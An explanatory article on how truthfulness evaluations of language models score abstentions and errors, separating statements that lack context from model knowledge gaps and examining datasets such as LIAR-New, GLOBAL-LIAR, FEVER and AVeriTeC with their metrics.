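# Telling "I lack the context to judge" apart from confident errors in truthfulness evaluation

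## What a truthfulness test measures and how an answer can fail

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a vast body of text and uses them to produce new text. A truthfulness test, also called a truthfulness evaluation, measures how well such a model can tell true statements from false ones. A researcher asks the model to judge each statement in a dataset, then compares its verdict with the reference label, which is the verdict that counts as correct. Human annotators or professional fact-checkers have usually set these labels in advance. The share of matches over a few thousand statements is the model's accuracy. Some tests use questions with short answers instead of statements, but the comparison works the same way.

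What a truthfulness test measures depends largely on which labels and replies the researcher allows. A binary test has two labels, true and false. A multiclass test has more. For example, PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates statements on six levels, from "true" down to "pants on fire". The permitted replies are a separate choice. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) tried several prompts on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. One prompt allowed only 0 for false or 1 for true. This format is a forced choice, since the model cannot decline to give a verdict. GPT-4 sometimes replied "0.5" anyway, so the researchers wrote another prompt that allowed it. Under that prompt, 0.5 is an abstention, meaning any response that declines to give a verdict, whatever the reason.

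The new prompt invited the model to answer 0.5 if it was uncertain or if the statement did not make clear what it referred to, so the same number could mean either. A PolitiFact prompt in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), a study of labelling by language models, also combines different reasons in one answer. Besides the six ratings, it includes "no verdict" for a statement that lacks context or for which there is not enough information. A researcher can tell from such replies that the model withheld judgement, but not whether the problem was in the statement or in the model.

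### Two causes and one behaviour

Pelrine and colleagues use "The senator said the earth is flat" as an example of a statement that nobody can assess. The sentence does not name the senator, and it may be true of one senator and false of all the others. Even a fact-checker with a full archive of speeches could not judge it any better than the model. This is missing context, which means that the input lacks information any judge would need. It is easy to overlook because a reader who knows the earth is not flat may quickly answer "false", although the claim is about what somebody said.

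How much context is enough is partly a matter of convention. Pelrine and colleagues concede that no statement is free of context if the idea is taken to the extreme, since a speaker could have in mind an imaginary world where the earth is flat. For their dataset, LIAR-New, they counted a statement as having enough context if a model with ordinary background knowledge could reasonably evaluate it as it stands.

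Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo." The sentence is complete and false, and anyone can check it on a map, since Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau in West Africa. But a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for judging the sentence. This is a knowledge gap, meaning that the input has a definite answer but the model does not know it or cannot work it out. The strongest models of 2026 very likely know where Bissau is, but every model lacks some facts. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, observe that leading models without search tools still get plain factual questions wrong. They recommend testing with rare facts, such as which US television station first showed a particular Canadian reality series.

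One way to tell the two causes apart is to give the same sentence to a well-informed person. If that person can settle it, the model has a knowledge gap. If the person also has to ask "which senator?", the context is missing. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, stress that better training cannot fix missing context, because the problem arises when the user supplies too little. The problem is not rare, and they cite an earlier finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, are ambiguous. A knowledge gap is specific to one model and may be gone in the next. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research, make much the same distinction between reasons to abstain that lie in the query and reasons that lie in the model's knowledge. They also list queries about things no human or model could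 know. These fit neither category, because the wording is complete but there is no fact to look up.

A confident error is a wrong verdict given without any sign of doubt. Yona and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for this behaviour, while many other researchers apply it to any wrong answer. Missing context and knowledge gaps can each lead a model either to make a confident error or to admit that it cannot judge. Given the claim about the senator, a model may reply that it cannot tell without a name, or it may reply "false". Given the claim about Bissau, it may admit that it does not know the city, or it may reply "true".

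A wrong answer alone is therefore weak evidence of its cause. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 model for Walter Matthau's first movie. It answered "The Gangster" every time, but the reference answer was "The Kentuckian". The model may have lacked the fact, or the question may have been ambiguous, since "first movie" could mean the first credited role or the earliest appearance on screen. The model also named the right voice actor for a cartoon character when it always picked its most likely words, but sometimes named the wrong one when its word choice was partly random, an error that neither missing context nor ignorance explains.

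In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied errors on known facts more closely. They asked three small open models trivia questions and counted a fact as known if a model consistently got it right when asked directly. Then they changed the prompt without changing the question and collected the facts that the model now got wrong. As a check, they used steering, which shifts a model's internal activations towards truthful answers and can help only if the model has stored the fact. Steering cut errors on known facts by up to 22%, and errors on unknown facts by less than 8%. The models made some of the errors on known facts with high certainty. So a confident error doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, and adding facts won't fix every such error.

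### Why "aleatoric" and "epistemic" do not quite fit

Statistics has an older, similar distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and remains however much information you have, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and can be removed with more information. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but could resolve only the second by looking up the answer. They add that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that has to decide anyway, but matters once the agent can refuse or wait. A forced-choice test doesn't let the model do either, so the source remains irrelevant there.

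In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) describe how the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is usually applied to language models. Uncertainty from ambiguous or underspecified input counts as aleatoric and calls for a clarifying question or an abstention. Uncertainty from limits in the model's knowledge counts as epistemic and calls for hedging, tools or a better model. The advice is sensible, but the labels are awkward, because which senator the speaker meant isn't random and a single name removes the doubt. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the uncertainty in an underspecified question seems irreducible when the system can only answer, but becomes reducible once it can ask a question back.

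Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what kind of information one may collect. Suppose a hidden fair coin has landed on 0 or 1. All the training data come from region A, where the labels are unrelated to the coin, but the query is about region B, where the label equals the coin's value. No amount of training data from A reduces the one bit of uncertainty about the query, while a single observation from B removes it entirely.

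Young's construction is not about language, but the senator example works the same way. One word from the speaker would reveal which senator they had in mind, while ten thousand more articles about senators would not. Under the standard mathematical measure, all the uncertainty in Young's example is epistemic, whereas the usual translation treats missing context as aleatoric. Naming the causes directly is safer. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by separating "data uncertainty" from "model uncertainty" and distinguishing both from the aleatoric and epistemic categories.

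### Right behaviour and remedy, case by case

The table crosses the state of the statement with what the model did.

| What the model did | Can a judge settle the statement as given? **Yes** (Bissau) | Can a judge settle the statement as given? **No** (the senator) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a verdict that matches the reference label | Right behaviour. No remedy needed. | A lucky match. The model should have abstained and named what was missing. Remedy: train or prompt it to check for missing context. |
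| Gave a different verdict, with no sign of doubt | Confident error. The model should have answered "false", or abstained if it did not know. Remedy: reduce overconfidence; supply the fact if the model lacks it. | Confident error. The model should have asked which senator. Remedy: reduce overconfidence and train the check for missing context. |
| Abstained | Right behaviour if the model has a knowledge gap. Remedy: let it look the fact up. If it did know, the remedy is to make it less cautious. | Right behaviour. Remedy: supply the name and ask again. |

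Wen and colleagues use a similar grid to define their measures, but their rows depend on a human label for whether the model ought to abstain. That label is fixed in advance for all models, so it can't reflect what a particular model knows. Annotators who look only at the statement about Bissau will mark it as one to answer. If a model has never encountered the city and says so, its abstention is counted as needless, which lowers its "abstention precision", the share of its abstentions that were right.

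Real replies also fall between the rows, such as "probably true, though I am not sure where Bissau is". Yona and colleagues would not call this a hallucination, because the model tells the reader it is unsure. A grader who extracts only the word "true" ignores that warning and records the same mistake as for a flat assertion.

### Coverage, accuracy and confidence

When models may abstain, accuracy over all items no longer describes them well, and researchers report two numbers in its place. Coverage is the share of items on which the model gives a verdict. Selective accuracy is its accuracy on those items alone. If a test has N items and the model gives verdicts on A of them, E of which are wrong, then

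coverage = A / N

selective accuracy = (A − E) / A

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why both are necessary. One model answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right. Another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. On a test of 10,000 questions, the first model gives 495 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and the second gives 7,200 right and 800 wrong. The second model has higher overall accuracy (72% against 4.95%), but it also gives wrong answers to more of the questions (8% against 0.05%). Neither figure shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. A model can lower its error count even by withholding answers at random.

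Choosing well which answers to withhold requires some measure of confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the answer is right. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right, over many answers. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In an example from Yona and colleagues, a model states a confidence of 0.6 on each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. Its calibration is perfect, but it has no discrimination because the 40 wrong answers have the same confidence as the 60 right ones. Any cut-off therefore either keeps all 100 answers or withholds them all. Now suppose another model states 0.9 on its 60 right answers and 0.8 on its 40 wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, but withholding answers below 0.85 removes every error and keeps every right answer.

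Abstention therefore depends on discrimination, which is only moderate in real models. In a simulation with good calibration and roughly typical discrimination, Yona and colleagues found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required withholding 52% of the correct answers.

Researchers commonly measure discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Taparia and colleagues used it to test a different signal for each cause. For knowledge gaps, they trained five variants of one model and measured how much the variants' answers disagreed. On trivia questions this signal scored 0.50 for both models they tried, possibly because variants of one model share its gaps. Their signal for ambiguous input, disagreement across paraphrases of the question,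 scored higher, at 0.71 and 0.76. It is doubtful, though, that this signal detects missing context, since every faithful paraphrase of the senator sentence still lacks the name, and a model may answer "false" to all of them.

A single confidence score also doesn't show why a model is uncertain. A model could assign 0.5 to the statement about the senator because the name is missing and 0.5 to the one about Bissau because its training data didn't cover the city, and both scores could be well calibrated. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that when researchers extract a score from a model's internal activations, 0.5 may reflect real uncertainty in the model or only an extraction method that cannot tell true from false.

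## Forcing every statement into true or false

A forced-choice test with two labels yields even less information than a confidence score. For each statement, the researcher gets a single word or digit and marks it right or wrong. To interpret those marks for statements that cannot be judged, someone first has to identify those statements. Pelrine and colleagues did this for LIAR-New, so their results show how models behave both on statements that can be judged and on those that cannot. The models date from 2023 or earlier, but the problem lies mostly in the format, because even a stronger model cannot recover a name missing from its input.

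### LIAR-New and its Possibility labels

LIAR-New contains 1,957 statements that PolitiFact checked between late September 2021 and mid-November 2022. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so the model was unlikely to have seen the verdicts on them. Each statement has PolitiFact's six-level rating and a Possibility label, which three annotators assigned based on whether the text gives enough context for a verdict.

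| Label | Meaning | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | The claim is clear, or the missing context makes little difference | "At the press conference, Senator X said the earth is flat." It hardly matters which press conference. | 927 |
| Hard | Important context is missing, but a judge may be able to work it out | "Senator X is against the $15 million cut." A search might reveal which cut. | 581 |
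| Impossible | The missing context cannot be recovered, or there is no claim | "The senator said the earth is flat", or the bare heading "On the shape of the earth" | 449 |

Strictly speaking, only the first kind of Impossible statement lacks context. A bare heading asserts nothing, so it can't be judged until someone supplies the claim.

A statement labeled Impossible can still have a firm rating from PolitiFact, because the fact-checkers could find out who was speaking, when, and what picture or video went with the words. Pelrine and colleagues gave the models only the sentence, so the reference label may depend on context the models didn't have.

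### How a guess becomes a mark

The forced prompt let GPT-4 reply only with 0 or 1. To mark the replies, the researchers reduced PolitiFact's six ratings to two. "Pants on fire", "false" and "mostly false" became false, while "half true", "mostly true" and "true" became true. They marked a reply correct if it matched the reduced rating, whatever the model's reason for giving it.

To see some of those reasons, the researchers used another prompt, which asked for an analysis followed by a score from 0 to 100, split at 50 into false and true. They sampled 50 right and 50 wrong answers on statements that an early version of their labels classed as Impossible. In some of the right answers, GPT-4 had supplied the missing context itself. Given "There are 63 million abortions a year in this country", it assumed that the country was the United States and cited a figure of 862,320 for 2017. That assumption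 is probably right for a statement from PolitiFact, which mostly covers American politics, but it could mislead a user in another country.

Other correct answers were closer to luck. One statement was "A Phoenix TV station aired the election results more than a week early." GPT-4 suggested that somebody might have mistaken a forecast for results, then wrote that it could not confirm or deny the claim without more information. PolitiFact had rated the statement "half true" because the station had accidentally shown mock results. GPT-4's score fell on the same side of the true/false divide as PolitiFact's rating, so it counted as correct.

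GPT-4's reply to "A royal guard member collapsed because of the COVID-19 vaccine" was just as explicit about uncertainty. It noted that the statement gave no country, date or source, and scored the claim at exactly 50, which counted as an error. The two replies therefore received opposite marks, although both included the caveat that the statement could not be settled.

A third statement was about images that supposedly showed climate change destroying Greenland's ice sheet and harming a polar bear. GPT-4 could not see any images, but it took them at face value and gave a score of 70. PolitiFact had rated the statement false because the picture of Greenland had nothing to do with the picture of the bear. GPT-4's answer here is much closer to a confident error than its reply about the royal guard, but both received the same mark. Pelrine and colleagues note that the two errors may need very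 different remedies, and a developer cannot tell from the marks which one to try.

A refusal to judge a statement can end up being scored as a guess. When asked to score 1,267 test statements from LIAR, an older PolitiFact dataset, on a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4 gave no usable number for 69. One of the researchers read all 69 and found that none could be judged without more information. They included "On redistricting" and "I said no to these big bank bailouts". To keep the results comparable with earlier studies, the researchers replaced each refusal with a random label, so about half of these correct refusals would be expected to count as errors.

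### A model that did best where nobody could judge

Pelrine and colleagues compared GPT-4 with RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model from 2019. They trained RoBERTa on two versions of LIAR, one with all six ratings and one with only two. The table gives percentage accuracy on LIAR-New, followed in brackets by macro F1, which is explained below.

| Model and format | Possible | Hard | Impossible | All |
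|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, forced 0 or 1 | 91.0 (73.7) | 74.0 (68.8) | 71.0 (58.5) | 81.2 (68.8) |
| GPT-4, score split at 50 | 82.9 (61.5) | 64.6 (61.1) | 56.1 (49.9) | 71.3 (60.5) |
| RoBERTa, trained on six ratings | 79.4 (57.3) | 63.9 (60.9) | 83.6 (71.5) | 75.8 (64.0) |
| RoBERTa, trained on two labels | 71.9 (55.3) | 60.1 (58.2) | 76.2 (66.1) | 69.4 (60.3) |

GPT-4 did worse with less context, as expected of a model that relies on what a statement claims. Both versions of RoBERTa did best on the Impossible statements. They cannot have identified the senator, so they must have relied on something else that correlates with PolitiFact's ratings. Pelrine and colleagues suspect they used wording patterns that are specific to this kind of data and will not carry over to other settings.

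Their other experiments support this. The six-rating RoBERTa was 50.0% accurate with three labels on English articles from other fact-checking sites, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4. Some of the LIAR test statements that RoBERTa got right and GPT-4 got wrong were also near-copies of statements in RoBERTa's training data.

Nobody has identified the cues, but they are probably not just a few telltale words. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, trained a simple classifier on the 40 most frequent words in each of many datasets. In one collection, over 99% of tweets mentioning Biden were labeled "false", and the classifier did far better than chance. On LIAR-New it did slightly worse than chance. They warn that when many statements cannot be judged, comparing models may reward the best "shortcut learner" instead of the best judge of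 truth. On LIAR-New's Impossible statements, a researcher looking only at accuracy would pick RoBERTa over GPT-4.

Converting RoBERTa's probabilities to "true" or "false" removes some evidence of uncertainty. A probability of 0.5 means the model is completely uncertain. On the 69 LIAR statements that GPT-4 refused to score, RoBERTa's probabilities were on average 0.23 away from 0.5, compared with 0.34 on the rest.

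Training on such labels may also make a model less accurate. When Pelrine and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on LIAR's ratings, its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.2%. They suggest that Impossible statements in the training data may have been especially damaging, though they did not test this.

### Always answering "false"

LIAR-New is unbalanced, with 1,663 of its 1,957 statements (85.0%) on the false side. Of these, 359 are rated "pants on fire", 1,067 "false" and 237 "mostly false". A program that always answers "false" would therefore be 85.0% accurate, which beats GPT-4's 81.2%. The researchers left 27 statements from September 2021 out of their experiments, so the program's accuracy on the remaining statements would be between 84.8% and 86.2%.

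The same arithmetic shows how a model can look competent on statements it cannot judge. Let b be the share of statements whose reference label is "false", and let q be the share of the time that a model answers "false" without regard to the content. Its expected accuracy is

accuracy = q × b + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

If 85% of the statements are false (b = 0.85), a model that guesses "false" half the time gets 50% right. One that guesses "false" 80% of the time gets 0.68 + 0.03 = 71%, which happens to be GPT-4's accuracy on the Impossible statements. The format of the prompt can change how readily a model answers "false", which may partly explain why GPT-4 did 15 points worse on those statements when it gave a score from 0 to 100.

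Because of this imbalance, Pelrine and colleagues also report macro F1. For one label, F1 combines precision (how many of the model's "true" verdicts are right) with recall (how many of the true statements it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for "true" and the F1 for "false", so the rare label counts as much as the common one. The program that always answers "false" has an F1 of 91.9 on "false" and 0 on "true", for a macro F1 of about 46. GPT-4 scores 68.8, which correctly places it well above that program.

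Macro F1 also helps separate guessing from the use of cues. The blind guesser who answers "false" 80% of the time has a macro F1 of about 50 when b is 0.85. GPT-4's 58.5 on the Impossible statements is somewhat higher, which fits the finding that its assumptions about context were sometimes right. RoBERTa's 71.5 is much higher, so its success there didn't come only from answering "false" often.

But macro F1 corrects only for the imbalance between the labels. It still counts PolitiFact's rating as the right answer even when the sentence doesn't contain enough information to support any rating. RoBERTa's best macro F1, like its best accuracy, is on the Impossible statements, so an evaluator who switched from accuracy to macro F1 would still reward RoBERTa for verdicts it had no basis for giving.

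Accuracy and macro F1 together also limit how many Impossible statements can be true. RoBERTa's accuracy of 83.6% and macro F1 of 71.5 mean that it correctly called about 9% of the statements "true". It got another 16.4% wrong. Even if all of those were true statements it had called "false", no more than 26% of the statements would have "true" as their reference label. Always answering "false" would therefore get at least 74% on the Impossible statements, which is better than GPT-4's 71.0%.

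### The same statements in French

If a model fills in missing context, the language of the statement might affect what it fills in. Two of the researchers, both native French speakers, translated LIAR-New into French by hand, and the team ran GPT-4 on the translations. With the forced prompt, macro F1 over all statements fell from 68.8 to 61.8, although accuracy hardly changed (81.2% to 80.5%). Pelrine and colleagues suggest that part of the drop could come from a change in the assumed context. For example, GPT-4 might take "the president" to mean the American president in English and the French president in French.

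They offer this tentatively, noting that Possible statements, which need no guess about context, lost a little less than the others. That holds for macro F1 when GPT-4 gave scores from 0 to 100, where the drop was 1.6 points on Possible statements, 2.2 on Hard and 3.5 on Impossible. With the forced prompt, the drops were 7.6, 8.2 and 5.0, so Impossible statements lost the least, and accuracy on them rose from 71.0% to 73.9%. The idea is plausible, but these figures barely support it. Asking the model which president it had assumed would test the idea directly.

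GPT-4 declined to give a number for 107 statements in French, of which 62 were Impossible and 30 Hard, but for only one in English. If the researchers filled these gaps at random, as they generally did, some of the drop in the French scores reflects sensible refusals.

### Forcing a verdict after "unclear"

LIAR-New shows how forced choice affects the judging of statements that lack context, whereas *GLOBAL-LIAR* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) uses statements that a well-informed person could mostly judge. Its 600 statements come from six world regions, and half are true. The true statements came from established newspapers. The false ones came from the fact-checking service of the news agency AFP and included only those that needed no extra context, such as an image. At least one model classified "The Russian government has required polygamy for its male citizens" as unclear. That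 statement is false and can be judged without further context, so a model that cannot judge it has a knowledge gap.

Mirza and colleagues had versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 label each statement "true", "false" or "unclear" five times, then repeated the test with only "true" and "false". They report that the models did much worse when forced to choose, but the two scores are for different statements. The three-label score is for each model's "Baseline Set", the statements for which at least three of its five original answers were "true" or at least three were "false". The forced score is for the remaining statements, the "Unclear Set".

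The table covers the 300 statements from before the models' training cutoff. The F1 scores come from the study, and the accuracies are calculated from its counts and F1 scores. The accuracies for the Unclear Set are upper limits because a few replies were neither "true" nor "false".

| Model (2023 version) | Unclear Set: true + false statements | F1: forced on Unclear / three labels on Baseline | Accuracy: forced on Unclear / three labels on Baseline |
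|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March | 9 + 57 | 59.3 / 89.8 | 83% / 86% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 15 + 45 | 53.7 / 87.0 | 68% / 83% |
| GPT-4, March | 9 + 19 | 77.8 / 91.3 | 86% / 90% |
| GPT-4, June | 42 + 12 | 72.5 / 90.7 | 65% / 91% |

Mirza and colleagues conclude that forcing a decision brings no gain and that "unclear" should be its own category. Adding the category may be good advice, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of forcing. A model that says "unclear" on the statements it finds difficult will do worse on those statements under any format. Measuring the effect of the format would require comparing both prompts on the same statements.

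The gap in F1 also exaggerates the difference for some models. F1 here is calculated only for the label "true", and it falls when true statements are rare, as they are in the Unclear Set of GPT-3.5's March version. That model's F1 was 30 points lower on this set, but its accuracy may have been only 3 points lower. Always answering "false" would have been right on 57 of the 66 statements, or 86%, so the model's forced verdicts show little sign of hidden knowledge. GPT-4's March version may have got up to 24 of the 28 statements in its Unclear Set right, compared with 19 for always answering "false". Its "unclear" answers may therefore have concealed some knowledge, although 28 statements are too few to be sure.

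### Is "Impossible" only a matter of degree?

Pelrine and colleagues concede that every statement depends on some context, so one could object that the line between Hard and Impossible is arbitrary. They reply that they never meant their definitions to be watertight, and that the label Hard exists for the cases in between.

Their own annotation shows how much the labels depend on where the line is drawn. At first, two annotators each labelled half the dataset using only two labels, which gave 1,063 Impossible statements, more than half of the total. When each annotator then labelled 100 statements from the other's half, they disagreed with the original label on 72 of the 200. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was only 0.31. The team added the label Hard, recruited a third annotator and relabelled everything, and the number of Impossible statements fell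 to 449.

Even then, for 342 statements at least one annotator chose Possible and another chose Impossible. On 127 of these, all three annotators chose different labels. The team had the annotators review and discuss such conflicts, and settled milder disagreements by majority vote. They report that their experimental conclusions were much the same with the old and new labels. So the exact count of 449 deserves little weight, but the pattern across the labels does not seem to depend on it.

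Some of the disagreement may also come from readers who missed an ambiguity. Thibault and colleagues, some of whom also worked on LIAR-New, had eight experts label whether statements from 29 datasets could be judged. Pairs of experts agreed 76.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.52. The researchers point out that a majority vote can be wrong, because a statement is ambiguous if one person thinks of a second plausible context, even if everyone else missed it. Majority votes may therefore undercount the statements that cannot be judged.

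Thibault and colleagues also tested whether the problem shows up in the marks for individual statements. They had GPT-4o search the web and give true-or-false verdicts on samples from many datasets, and they used the same model to label which statements could be judged. Models did better on datasets where more statements could be judged (a correlation of 0.56). For individual statements, however, knowing whether a statement could be judged hardly helped to predict whether the verdict would be marked correct (a macro F1 of 56.0 over all the data, where chance is 50). Some of this is due to noise in the labels, but a researcher still cannot infer from a right or wrong mark whether the statement had enough context.

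A verdict marked wrong can also have valid reasoning behind it. Two experts read the explanations that GPT-4, again with web search, gave for 100 LIAR-New verdicts that did not match the reference label. They agreed that 55 of the explanations were valid and 30 were not. PolitiFact had rated one of the statements false because it accompanied a fake video, but the statement did not mention the video and was true on its own. Among 100 verdicts that did match, the experts found only one explanation invalid. On this evidence, scores for forced verdicts with search understate what the model can do, although the experts had initially agreed on only 60% of the explanations.

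### What newer tests have changed

*CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), a later study of systems that detect misinformation, reuses LIAR-New but drops the Impossible statements, so that it scores the systems only on claims that somebody could assess. This removes a source of meaningless scores, but also the statements that would show whether a system notices missing context.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on PolitiFact claims, changing both the input and the available answers. Each prompt includes the name of the person who made the claim. That would supply the missing name in "I said no to these big bank bailouts", though not the date or the bailouts in question. The paper also adds "Not Enough Information" to PolitiFact's six ratings, so a model that still cannot judge a claim no longer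 has to choose a truth rating.

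## Verdict scales with more than two labels

Extra labels solve the problem only if one of them lets the model reply that it cannot judge. Labels that mark degrees of truth still force it to give a verdict. PolitiFact's six ratings, for example, form an ordinal scale, ordered by degree of truth, so calling a "false" statement "mostly false" is a smaller mistake than calling it "true". A label such as "not enough information" lies off this scale. It doesn't indicate how true the statement is, so it has no place in the order and no defined distance from "true" or "false".

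### Why "half true" is a verdict

PolitiFact's fact-checkers knew what had happened at the Phoenix TV station when they rated that claim "half true", and learning more would probably not have changed their rating. GPT-4 could neither confirm nor deny the claim and needed more information to choose a rating.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* includes definitions of the ratings in its prompts, and these also assume a well-informed judge. A "half true" statement is partly accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context. A "mostly false" one has an element of truth but ignores critical facts. A judge must know the omitted facts to apply either rating. "Mostly true" covers accurate statements that need "clarification or additional information", meaning information that the audience needs and the judge must already have.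 This definition is easy to misread as covering statements that the judge lacks the information to assess.

The scale also measures more than truth. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) merges "pants on fire" with "false", on the grounds that the extra rating records only how ridiculous a claim is.

A score from 0 to 100 is more ambiguous than a rating, since 50 can mean "half true" or "no idea". Pelrine and colleagues' prompt defined only the two ends of the scale, as definitively false and definitively true. When they dropped the LIAR-New statements that GPT-4 had scored from 49 to 51, its accuracy rose from 71.3% to 81.1%. They treat these scores as the model's most uncertain answers, which fits its score of exactly 50 for the royal guard claim. But the cut-off between "true" and "false" was also at 50, so dropping these scores would probably have raised accuracy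 even if they had all meant "half true". Asking separately how true the statement is and whether there is enough information to judge it would avoid the ambiguity.

### A class or a way out

"Cannot judge" can be a class, meaning it is the reference label for some items and a model earns a point for matching it. It can also be a refusal option, which a model may use on any item but which is never the reference label.

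Every statement in GLOBAL-LIAR is labelled true or false, so "unclear" is a refusal option. Mirza and colleagues also report a "certainty rate", the share of statements that got at least three matching verdicts of "true" or "false" in five tries. This is a kind of coverage, but it mixes refusal with inconsistency. Two answers of "true", two of "false" and one of "unclear" lower it as much as five answers of "unclear".

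*Large Language Models Require Curated Context* shows how hard it is to turn a refusal option into a class afterwards. PolitiFact never rates a claim "not enough information", so the researchers left that label out of their main scores. They analyzed it separately, using the tests in which each prompt included summaries of fact-checks from a database. They counted the evidence as sufficient if it included the summary for the claim being judged, as it did for 97% of claims. A model that never abstained would therefore have been 97% accurate at judging whether the evidence was sufficient. The models abstained on about 10% of claims, so at most about three in ten of their abstentions could have been right. Their accuracy on this task was high, but they did poorly at deciding when to abstain.

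The label "not enough information" also changed its meaning between prompts. Without summaries, the model was to use it if the model itself did not have enough information. With summaries, the model was to use it if the summaries were not relevant to the claim. The rates at which a model used the label under the two prompts therefore measure different things.

A class for items that cannot be settled can show whether a model recognises them, but, like the labels in Wen and colleagues' grid, it cannot give credit for admitting a knowledge gap. A refusal option lets each model withhold answers according to what it knows, and the researcher can then report coverage and selective accuracy. But without reference labels for the items that cannot be judged, the researcher cannot tell from those numbers whether a particular refusal was justified.

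### What the third label is about

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims for *FEVER* by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info", choosing the last if nothing in Wikipedia could settle it. "Not enough info" therefore describes how a claim relates to one fixed source.

Their example is the claim "Shakira is Canadian". A sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute it, because people can hold two citizenships and the researchers did not want annotators to rely on their own knowledge of the world. A model that had learned in training which citizenships Shakira holds might answer "refuted", which would be factually correct but marked wrong. Errors on this kind of item can therefore come from using knowledge beyond the given sentence.

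FEVER's third label, "not enough info", hardly covers missing context, because the researchers excluded the 6.63% of claims that annotators flagged as too vague or ambiguous, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered." The scoring also makes the label an easy answer, because a system must return the right evidence sentences to get credit for "supported" or "refuted", but not for "not enough info". Since the test set has equal numbers of all three labels, a program that always answers "not enough info" would score 33.3%, which is higher than the 31.87% scored by the best system that Thorne and colleagues built in 2018.

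Later users of a dataset can also remove the label. *TRUE* (2022), a study of methods for checking factual consistency, counts FEVER's supported claims as consistent and all others as inconsistent. That is reasonable if the only question is whether a text supports a claim, but it gives "Shakira is Canadian" the same label as a claim that Wikipedia contradicts.

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, collected 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Their annotators first added missing context to the claims. For example, they changed "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" to "Nigeria has 21 million unemployed young men and women", because the speaker was a Nigerian presidential candidate. They recorded other details, such as the date, in separate fields. Whether "Israel already had 50% of its population vaccinated" is true depends on the date, so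 an evaluator who gives a model only the claim's text leaves out context the model needs while keeping a firm reference label.

AVeriTeC applies "not enough evidence" to claims for which annotators could not find sufficient evidence in web pages published before the claim. This label depends on the evidence retrieved, so a better search might change it. A fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but leave out important context. Both are findings about the claim, and a judge needs evidence to reach them.

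CT-FAN-22 consists of articles that 20 fact-checking websites had assessed, labelled "true", "partially false", "false" or "other". Pelrine and colleagues object that "other" means only that nobody had verified an article for this dataset, not that it is unverifiable. The label comes closest to recording how far the judges had got, which a model cannot work out from the article. The researchers marked all of GPT-4's answers on these articles wrong. When they removed the articles, its accuracy rose from 67.8% to 71.4% in English and from 57.6% to 63.6% in German.

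GPT-4's accuracy rose only because the same number of right answers was divided by a smaller total. The English accuracies imply that about 31 of the 612 test articles were labelled "other". The published count is 55, but with that figure the four label counts add up to 710 rather than 612. Macro F1 in English rose much more, from 42.8 to 58.6, mainly because the average no longer included a class on which GPT-4 was bound to score zero.

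### "Missing context" as a fact-checker's rating

Fact-checkers and social media platforms also use "missing context" as a rating for claims that mislead by leaving something out. Suppose somebody posts "Senator X voted against the school meals bill", but the senator did so only to support a more generous bill on the same day. A fact-checker who knows about the other bill can rate the post "missing context". PolitiFact might call it "half true" or "mostly false", and in AVeriTeC it would count as cherry-picking. The fact-checker has the context that readers of the post lack. If the post said only "the senator", the fact-checker would also lack context, because they wouldn't know which senator it meant.

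If a researcher put every claim rated "missing context" into a "cannot judge" class, the reference labels would be wrong. A model that found the other bill and called the post misleading would lose the point to one that said it could not judge. A model's reply that "this claim is missing context" is just as ambiguous, so a grader has to check whether the model then names the omitted fact or asks for it.

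### Agreeing that evidence is insufficient, but not why

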